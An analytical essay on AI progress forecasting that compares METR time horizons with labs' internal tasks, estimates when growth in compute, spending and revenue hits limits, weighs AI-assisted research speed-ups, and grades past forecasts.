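METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, so they are easier to score than most work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares models' performance on these tasks with new data from OpenAI and Google on the companies' own research tasks. He converts ECI scores into METR horizons and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon on Google's (about 9 minutes).

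Some of this gap comes from comparing an estimate with a measurement, because METR has not measured a horizon of 26.7 hours. METR had also warned that horizons would vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, and that models do worse on messy work. Still, with a gap of more than a hundredfold, a one-day horizon should not be read as the ability to do a day of ordinary work. Separately, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

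An 80% horizon can also be misleading when models fail at tasks for reasons unrelated to length. If a quarter of a company's requests are too vague for anyone to complete, no model can succeed on 80% of them, and even a very capable model will have a measured horizon close to zero. Naam discusses impossible tasks as one of the objections to his comparison.

Naam's claim about growth matters more to forecasters than the gap itself. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. With a constant gap, forecasters could still extrapolate METR's trend and expect ordinary work to follow some years behind. If the slower growth continued, however, benchmark progress would be a poor guide to how quickly AI becomes useful, even if METR's measurements were all correct. But four months is less than one doubling at METR's original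 rate, so the new series is too short to show that ordinary work follows a slower trend.

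## Growth in compute, money and staff at young companies

A young company can increase its resources several-fold in a year because it starts with little and can take resources from others. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Allowing for better chips, OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. OpenAI therefore grew partly by using a larger share of the world's chips, which it can't keep doing once it has most of them.

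Staff numbers have grown similarly. The Information reported that during 2023 Anthropic went from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770. By June 2026 Anthropic had roughly 5,000, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files*, which is growth of a little over threefold a year. Tripling for another five years would give Anthropic 1.2 million employees. These headcounts include salespeople and lawyers, so they are only a rough guide to the number of researchers. Some hiring also moves researchers from one company to another, such as from Google to Anthropic, which doesn't add to the number in the field.

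The growth in training compute began well before most of the labs were founded. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, seven years before the transformer was introduced. For the leading language models since 2020, its estimate is about fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. In September 2010, researchers at Johns Hopkins University published a recurrent language model that took 5.4 × 10¹⁶ operations to train, which a single modern AI chip could do in a few minutes. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, nine billion times as many, which works out to growth of 4.7-fold a year between the two models.

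Training compute grew at almost the same rate after language models moved from LSTMs to transformers, but each increase became far more expensive. Quadrupling the 2010 training run meant leaving a computer on for longer, whereas quadrupling a leading run today can mean building a new data centre. Sixteen years of steady growth show that developers wanted more compute and could pay for it, but not that anyone can pay for the next few increases.

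### How long compute can keep quadrupling

Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that the cost of training the largest models rises 3.5-fold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips rises 49% a year. Together, these would increase training compute 5.2-fold a year (3.5 × 1.49), which is close to the measured growth.

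Developers have also been training models for longer. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2020 to longer runs, and considers runs much longer than a year unlikely. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would drop from 4.8-fold a year to just under threefold, unless developers added chips faster.

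To see how long fourfold growth could last, suppose that a resource stands at A, can't exceed L, and has to grow g-fold a year. The number of years left is

ln(L/A) / ln(g)

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If OpenAI wants four times as much computing power each year, and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much each year, its spending has to grow 2.7-fold a year (4/1.49). Suppose it can spend at most $1 trillion a year, which is about what the whole AI industry is spending on chips and data centres in 2026. That limit is 20 times OpenAI's 2026 spending, so the company would reach it in three years (ln(20)/ln(2.7) = 3.0), in 2029.

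Power and chips give similar dates:

| Limit | Starting point | Growth needed each year | Assumed ceiling | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | OpenAI's $50 billion in 2026 | 2.7-fold | $1 trillion a year | 2029 |
| Power | OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 | 3-fold | 100 gigawatts | mid-2029 |
| Chips | OpenAI and Anthropic with 20% of the world's AI computing power in May 2026 | 1.6-fold growth in their share | 100% | late 2029 |

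The ceilings for money and power are only illustrations. A hundred gigawatts is about a fifth of average electricity use in the United States, and a company might get more or be stopped well before that. But raising the ceiling tenfold would delay the date by only 2.3 years for money and 2.1 years for power.

The date when OpenAI and Anthropic would run out of chips depends more on how fast the world makes them. The table assumes that the world's total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI finds that sales have grown at that rate since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If total computing power grew threefold a year, as Epoch AI assumed in its May illustration, the two companies would have about 80% of it within five years and wouldn't run out until about the end of 2031.

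In August 2024, Epoch AI's report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be possible by 2030, with power and chips as the tightest constraints. Such a run would be 400 times as large as Grok 4's. At fivefold growth a year from July 2025, developers would reach that size in the spring of 2029.

In its November update, Epoch AI still writes that the trends appear set to continue through 2030. Its May analysis is more doubtful. Once the leading labs can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI began to accelerate economic growth dramatically. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because a lab can make its largest training run grow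 faster than its total computing power by giving that run a bigger share of that power. But a lab can't keep increasing that share for long, and the May analysis is more convincing about the years after 2028 because it covers how the growth would be funded.

If spending on training reached a ceiling, compute would grow more slowly. Better chips alone would still increase the compute that the same spending bought by about half each year.

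### Revenue and its base rates

The labs can spend investors' money for a few years, but after that their revenue has to pay for the chips. OpenAI's revenue grew from $2 billion a year at the end of 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) calls some of the fastest growth in corporate history. Epoch AI describes Anthropic's revenue growth in 2025, about tenfold, as the fastest ever for a company of its size.

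The annual accounts of four earlier companies show how unusual this is. Each took revenue from just over $10 billion a year to more than $100 billion:

| Company | Period | Years | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2006 to 2017 | 11 | 24% |
| Amazon | 2006 to 2015 | 9 | 29% |
| Facebook, now Meta | 2014 to 2021 | 7 | 38% |
| Nvidia | fiscal 2020 to 2025 | 5 | 64% |

All four are famous successes, so the typical fast-growing company with $10 billion of revenue must do worse than they did. Nvidia's growth is also a poor precedent, because it came largely from selling chips to AI companies.

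Anthropic has already far exceeded these growth rates. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September, or $68 billion annualized, which is twelve times the figure for the same months of 2025. But growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Extending the second quarter's growth would have produced a forecast of $28 billion for the third. Growth of 47% a quarter is still exceptional, at 4.7-fold a year, but it is much closer to OpenAI's long-run rate than to Anthropic's own long-run rate.

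The base rates suggest how fast a lab's computing power would grow if this exceptional period ended. Suppose a lab spends a constant share of its revenue on compute, and its revenue grows by 38% a year, as Meta's did. If chips keep improving at their present rate of 1.49-fold a year, the lab's computing power would grow 2.1-fold a year (1.38 × 1.49) instead of fourfold. If its revenue grew at Nvidia's rate, its computing power would grow 2.4-fold a year.

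Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, or nearly five years if revenue grew at Meta's pace. The commitments show that Anthropic's managers, who know the company's customers, expect much faster growth than that, but the commitments aren't independent evidence of future demand.

### OpenAI's missing $20 billion

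In September 2026, many news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue, which is sales over a short period, such as a month, scaled up to a full year, had reached $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected the figure to about $50 billion in October. Investors had wanted a figure they could compare with Anthropic's, so someone had recalculated OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method. When a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can count the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales.

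Both ways of counting are legitimate, but putting the $70 billion on a chart of OpenAI's earlier revenue mixes them and makes a change in accounting look like a dramatic acceleration. OpenAI ended 2025 at $21.4 billion. Reaching $70 billion by the end of September would have meant growth of 4.9-fold a year, while $50 billion means 3.1-fold, almost exactly the rate Epoch AI had found up to 2025.

Growth then stopped, and OpenAI ended November at roughly $50 billion again, about 20% below its internal expectations, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The table also includes two earlier figures from that year, one from Reuters' *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026) and one from Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026).

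| Period | Annualized revenue | Growth if it continued for a year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 to end of February 2026 | $21.4 billion to $25 billion | 2.5-fold |
| End of February to mid-August | $25 billion to $40 billion | 2.8-fold |
| Mid-August to end of September | $40 billion to $50 billion | 6-fold |
| End of September to end of November | $50 billion to $50 billion | none |

Neither of the last two rows is a good basis for a forecast. The sixfold rate is based on two rounded figures six weeks apart. If the true figures were $42 billion and $48 billion, the rate would be about threefold. Forlini reports that customers disliked the new model, which would explain the two flat months, and OpenAI could release a better one. Over the eleven months, revenue grew at an annual rate of 2.5-fold, slower than before but still far above the base rates.

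A longer slowdown would affect compute. OpenAI has about $130 billion in cash and expects to use $45 billion of it in 2026. At that rate the money would last almost three years, but less if spending keeps growing. Forlini also reports that the company is struggling to raise another $20 billion. So a few disappointing quarters could slow its computing plans well before a shortage of power or chips did.

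### From slower compute to slower capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a slowdown in compute would delay progress on METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. If training and experiments both get a constant share of a lab's compute, then over time

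growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant that they estimate from OpenAI's record since 2018. When the growth rate of compute halves, so does that of the horizon, because slower growth reduces both the size of training runs and the number of experiments. If efficiency gains depend on scale, as the comparisons of LSTMs and transformers suggest, that is another reason to expect algorithms to improve more slowly when compute does.

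OpenAI projects that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. With those projections, the formula implies that AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because the higher standard takes longer to reach and more of the progress towards it has to happen after the slowdown.

The effect would be large even for nearer goals. In the earlier example, Meta's revenue growth resulted in growth of 2.1-fold a year, which is about half of fourfold growth on a logarithmic scale. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in April 2026, and a working month is about 167 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 would take about 15 months at METR's rate since 2023, and almost two and a half years at half that rate.

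Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same methods with different amounts of compute. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, over about four orders of magnitude. The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models, though less after the researchers adjusted for how efficiently each had used its compute. They don't consider this decisive.

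A bigger problem with the historical evidence is that compute and the horizon both grew at fairly steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and any two things that grow steadily will appear proportional to each other, whether or not one causes the other. The years since 2024 are a better test, and they count against a strict version of the rule, because METR's horizon has grown much faster since then without a matching acceleration in training compute. Reasoning models are a likely reason, and the forecasting model doesn't account for new methods that get more out of the same compute. It is more useful as a warning about the direction and rough size of the effect than for predicting dates.

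METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives a milder forecast. It expects limits on compute to slow the horizon's growth somewhat, and companies to partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. It also expects AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours, which is about where the leading models are now.

### AI that speeds up AI research

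If AI can do the work of researchers, the labs could keep making progress even as growth in compute and hiring slows. Anthropic told investors that it plans to do this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as the core of Anthropic's business, and notes the company's warning that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this.

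Anthropic surveyed technical staff about Claude Mythos Preview, and the 130 who replied estimated on average that the model let them get about four times as much done as they would without AI. The poll was informal and voluntary, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. People also misjudge how much AI helps them. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated the benefit. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimates that the true figure for Anthropic's staff is about 1.6 times.

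Even a real fourfold gain in researchers' output wouldn't make progress four times as fast, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. Suppose multiplying their output by u multiplies the pace of progress by u^k, where k is below 1. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take a roughly 40-fold gain, about ten times what its staff had reported, which implies k is about 0.19. Greenblatt thinks a fourfold gain would speed up progress 1.75-fold, and Todd thinks a 1.6-fold gain would speed it up 1.2-fold. Both estimates imply k is about 0.4.

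| Gain in researchers' output | Faster progress if k = 0.19 | Faster progress if k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 4-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.75-fold |
| 6-fold | 1.4-fold | 2-fold |
| 40-fold | 2-fold | 4.4-fold |

If slower growth in compute halved the pace of progress, researchers would need a sixfold gain from AI to restore it under Greenblatt's assumption, and a 40-fold gain under Anthropic's. Anthropic's staff already report a gain not far below sixfold. Nobody has measured k directly, though it matters as much as the survey result.

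Anthropic also denied that AI had caused Mythos Preview's jump in capability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes its statement that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". The company had interviewed the people involved but acknowledged that it couldn't make the evidence public. METR's October assessment tentatively credited AI's help with much of Anthropic's acceleration, but it covers a longer period, so both can be right.

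By contrast, Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organisational investment. Yet in an interview The News International published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

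The October report deserves more weight because it rests on a measurement and because a company has little to gain from playing down its own progress. But both statements could be true. If discoveries are getting harder, or other inputs are growing more slowly, progress would slow down without AI's help, and AI could be contributing a lot even though the trend is steady. Kavukcuoglu didn't say how large the contribution was, so the remark can't settle the question.

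### Telling a surge from a lasting change

In the spring, Todd considered four explanations for Mythos Preview's jump. It could have been a fluke, or it could have come from an unusually large increase in training compute, from AI learning general skills that work on tasks of any length, or from researchers becoming much more productive. He thought the first two most plausible. Either would make the jump temporary, while the other two would lead to further acceleration.

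The first results suggested that the jump was temporary. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the earlier trend. This was weak evidence, because Opus 4.7 was a smaller kind of model and researchers had had little time to use Mythos Preview in building it. Todd had also asked whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing tenfold a year or whether its growth would slow towards OpenAI's rate, and the third-quarter results suggest that it is slowing. However, METR's October assessment found faster progress over a whole year, which is evidence against a temporary jump.

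Compute prices were another of his indicators. The cost of renting AI chips normally falls by about 30% a year, but it had just risen by 30% in four months. According to Nolan, Anthropic was still paying significantly more for short-term compute in the third quarter than under its long-term contracts. Prices would be high if AI's work were becoming much more valuable, but a shortage of chips would have the same effect.

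The amount of compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance would be more direct evidence. If a lab is progressing faster only because it has bought more chips, this amount should keep falling at its usual rate. If AI is making research more productive, it should fall faster, and keep doing so through several generations of models. The same should happen at other labs that use AI heavily, including Google DeepMind. A lab could also measure the productivity gain by randomly choosing which tasks its staff may use AI for, which would be more reliable than a survey.

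Large increases in compute have accompanied almost all the progress so far, so it is hard to tell how much of that progress compute caused. If compute only doubled in a year but capability kept rising at the old rate, that would be strong evidence that something else had become the main cause. By the calculations above, the labs' compute growth might slow to that rate around 2029, or sooner if investors lose patience.

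## How forecasters have argued, and how their forecasts turned out

Forecasters who expect fast progress and those who expect slow progress mostly have the same data. They disagree about which part of it to project forward, and some prefer a different history, such as earlier waves of excitement about AI or the decades factories took to adopt electricity.

### Forecasters who expect current methods to carry on

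The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding at the leading company and becomes superintelligent, both in 2027. The group now forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

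Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a simple way to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. They take the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtract 1, and assume that the result doubles at regular intervals. In August Kokotajlo estimated the present speed-up at 2, the doubling time at five months and the speed-up from an automated coder at 20. After subtracting 1 from each speed-up, growth from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

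The doubling time is based on only seven months of surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which the estimated speed-up rose from 1.25-fold to fourfold. That implies doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of respect for colleagues who thought the growth was slower. A doubling time of 3.5 months would move the date to November 2027, and two months would move it to about May 2027. The date therefore shifts by a year depending on how someone interprets the surveys.

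Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better software for AI agents would all keep producing gains through 2028. So far they have, but his numerical forecasts were mostly too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last or fade, so he often forecast a value halfway between the two outcomes. The faster trend continued, so his caution about a short record caused some of his errors.

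The leaders of the frontier labs have a fuller record than anyone else because they see unreleased models and internal data, but they also have products to sell. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors, and urged AI companies to slow down. A company rarely benefits from making such a request of its industry, so the warning is somewhat more credible than an ordinary sales pitch.

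### Forecasters waiting for a new paradigm

Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes systems that learn an internal model of how the world behaves and use it to plan. Gary Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, from the same year, calls for combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. The length of the transformer's record therefore hardly matters to either man's argument.

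Their view implies few predictions about the next year or two, but Marcus has made some. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the coming progress in mathematics. Todd recounts that Marcus called this "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems for which a mathematics institute offers a million dollars each. Marcus was wrong about what the existing approach could do, though he could still be right that AGI needs something else.

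A contributor to a 2022 forum discussion made a more statistical case for waiting. Earlier waves of excitement about machine learning had lasted about ten years and ended in a slump before the next big idea. The transformer came only about five years into the deep learning wave, before any slump. The contributor thought it had arrived unusually fast and was a single data point, so the next shift would probably come later than about 2022, the date implied by another five-year gap. They gave a 20% to 30% chance of human-level AI within about five years, and expected to move their estimate later if another year or two passed without a shift.

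The contributor was right to be cautious about architectures, since nothing has replaced the transformer on that scale. But during 2023 and 2024, anyone who followed the rule would have come to expect slower progress, just before capabilities began improving faster. The contributor had assumed that the date of human-level AI depended on a new architecture, so the argument barely allowed for large gains from training transformers differently.

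### Slow effects from capable systems

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the building of useful products and from their adoption by organisations. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity, because organisations have to change how they work and must be especially careful where mistakes are dangerous. They can therefore accept that capability will keep rising quickly. They extrapolate from more than a century of history, so the transformer's short history doesn't weaken their forecast.

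Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, also expects AGI to take decades, but he does not expect progress on benchmarks to be slow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* uses his disagreement with Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, to show that two people can make similar forecasts of next year's benchmark scores and still differ by decades on when AGI will arrive.

*What Will Transformers Transform?*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks (March 2023), compares language models with about 25 earlier developments that people took as signs of imminent human-level AI, from the search programs of the 1960s to the chess computer Deep Blue. None lived up to the early hype, though almost all proved useful. Laplace's rule would give the next one about a 4% chance of success if these were 25 independent failures, but they aren't, because Brooks lists deep learning and several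 of its products separately, and language models grew out of that same work. Any such list will also contain only failures until the first success. Brooks himself asks whether he is only matching patterns.

He also wrote that models of this kind would never produce original work by themselves, however large they got, and that any originality would come from some other engine attached to them. The models' mathematical work in 2026 counts against this, unless reinforcement learning is the other engine. He predicted too that no viable robot will make serious use of these models before 2030, which is still more than three years away.

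### Carlini's wide error bars

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, wrote in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025) that within five years language models might do most intellectual work better than experts, or might only have become cheaper and somewhat better. He wrote this in March 2025, a week before he joined Anthropic. Until about 2021 he had considered language models toys and had been fairly sure, wrongly, that training them to predict the next word could never give coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs.

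He argues that AI progress could plateau because a short run of growth can depend on money that later runs out. NASA received 0.1% of US federal spending in 1958. Its share grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, then halved within five years, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. Someone extrapolating in 1965 would have been badly wrong, but could have spotted the problem with simple arithmetic. At the growth rate of the previous four years, NASA would have taken the entire federal budget in a little over nine years. The same kind of calculation suggests that spending on training compute can't keep growing at its present rate much beyond 2029.

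Carlini still suspected that some fundamental limit would stop the exponential growth, but admitted he had no idea what it was. He wondered whether the burden of proof was on people who expected a trend that had held across six orders of magnitude to hold for three more, or on doubters like him. He advises doubters to write down in advance something that language models will never do, and to change their minds if a model does it. The last barrier he could think of was producing new knowledge. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, so a doubter who had chosen that barrier should have changed their mind by now.

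### Forecasts that have come due

In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, 169 people answered questions about AI, climate technology, weapons and disease. Some were experts and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions with known answers. Both groups had given low probabilities to the AI results that actually occurred:

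| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Forecasters in a later survey did much better on benchmarks. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI by 2040, forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compares their median forecasts with the results:

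| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 matches a strong human solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

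Almost half of the error in the revenue forecast came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave 2024 revenue as $4.7 billion, but it was about $6.4 billion at the end of the year. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $22 billion from the correct figure, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, scored her own answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated almost every benchmark and expected revenue of only $17 billion. She felt she had made the opposite mistakes in earlier years, underestimating benchmarks and overestimating practical use.

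Todd reviewed forecasts for the next period in October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. In August 2025, Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. Both forecasts were higher than most. Like most other forecasters, he correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

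Changes to FrontierMath complicate the comparison, but the forecast was still too low. In June 2026 the benchmark's developers corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If all those errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 58% on the old version, so some of the rise to 94% may come from the corrections. But models had already scored above Todd's forecast of 32% before the corrections.

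Even forecasts made a few months ahead were too low. In the spring of 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance that AI would score 90% or more on the hardest part of the benchmark by the end of the year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. A year later, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

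### Grading a scenario

The AI Futures Project grades *AI 2027* by comparing the pace of events with the pace in the scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated the overall pace at about 65% of what the scenario predicted. By August the estimate was 70% to 90%. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue. It also predicted that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* counts as a miss.

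The grade depends on choices that someone could reasonably make differently. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised it from about 65% to 75%. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the group's original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on their published graph, which contained an error.

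Public claims by famous people have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions. Only one came true, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses include Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code. The site picks the highest-profile predictions, so these five are weak evidence about forecasters in general. Grading predictions as hits or misses also leaves out how late they were. Todd found that when a company leader promised something in six months, someone who expected it in six to eighteen months would have done fairly well.

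### The correction to OpenAI's revenue

Several of these scores use revenue, and the widely reported figure of $70 billion for OpenAI in September turned out to be about $50 billion by the company's usual accounting. Even with the lower figure, the superforecasters' estimate was too low. They had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, a total Todd says the companies passed in July. The combined figure for the third quarter is $118 billion, with OpenAI at $50 billion and Anthropic at $68 billion. Anthropic counts sales through partners more generously, but its figure would have to fall by more than 40% to bring the total below $90 billion.

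*AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, so correcting OpenAI's figure doesn't change the comparison. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 looks far too high with either OpenAI figure.

The correction changes Cotra's score the most. She forecast $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026. With the inflated figure, the total without xAI would have been 25% above her forecast, but with the corrected figure it is 7% above. The December accounts could still change this.

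### What a good or bad record proves

All four AI results in the 2022 tournament came from the same fast improvement in language models. If they had been independent, the experts' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 500 and the superforecasters' to about 1 in 32,000, which would be reason not to trust either group. But if a single development had settled all four questions, the chance of all four results could be as high as the lowest probability each group gave. That is about 1 in 12 for the experts, which makes the results only a mild surprise, and 1 in 43 for the superforecasters, which is still a poor result.

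The later scores have the same problem. If reasoning models drove the acceleration that Epoch AI measured, a forecaster who underestimated those models would have been too low on many questions at once, so twenty misses in the same direction may reflect only one or two mistakes.

Benchmarks are also a favourable case for AI, because people write the questions so that a computer can mark the answers, and labs can then train models on similar work. The 2025 survey's forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Forecasters don't underestimate every technology, and in the 2022 tournament they were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

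Past underestimates don't show that the next forecast should be higher, because forecasters learn. Todd says his forecasts improved once he trusted the faster trend and thought about scores in ratios, so that a rise from 2% to 4% counted the same as one from 10% to 20%. If others have made the same corrections, raising their forecasts to allow for past errors would correct for those errors twice. Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 may have been too high for this reason. A forecast that proves too low can also have been reasonable at the time. If Todd thought the old and new trends equally likely in early 2025, a forecast between them was sensible, even though it was bound to look wrong whichever trend held.

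Forecasters' accuracy over a year or two hasn't shown whose longer-term forecasts to trust, either. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about risks by 2100. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, which modestly supports extrapolating over a few years.

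### Predictions of a stall

People who expected progress to stop soon have a worse record than people who extended the trend. Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. Carlini recalls people saying in the autumn of 2024 that language models had reached a plateau at GPT-4, shortly before reasoning models succeeded. In March 2025 he saw OpenAI's disappointing GPT-4.5 as a sign that the gains from buying more compute might fade. The Wharton team's sigmoid forecast of February 2026 proved wrong within months.

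Some of these forecasters correctly noticed that larger pretraining runs were giving smaller gains. GPT-4.5, for example, was a disappointment for its size. But they were wrong to conclude that AI progress as a whole was slowing, because reinforcement learning was just starting to produce gains.

Four years without a stall can rule out only a high annual risk of one. If the chance of a stall had been 50% a year since 2022, progress would have lasted this long only 6% of the time, compared with about half the time if the chance had been 15% a year. A forecaster can therefore reject the claim that a stall has been imminent all along and still give a fairly high chance of one by 2030.

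### Forecasts at the end of 2026

In spring 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August he moved it to November 2027, and was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, revenue and programmers' speed-up, gave almost the same date. Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic undermined the model behind all three methods.

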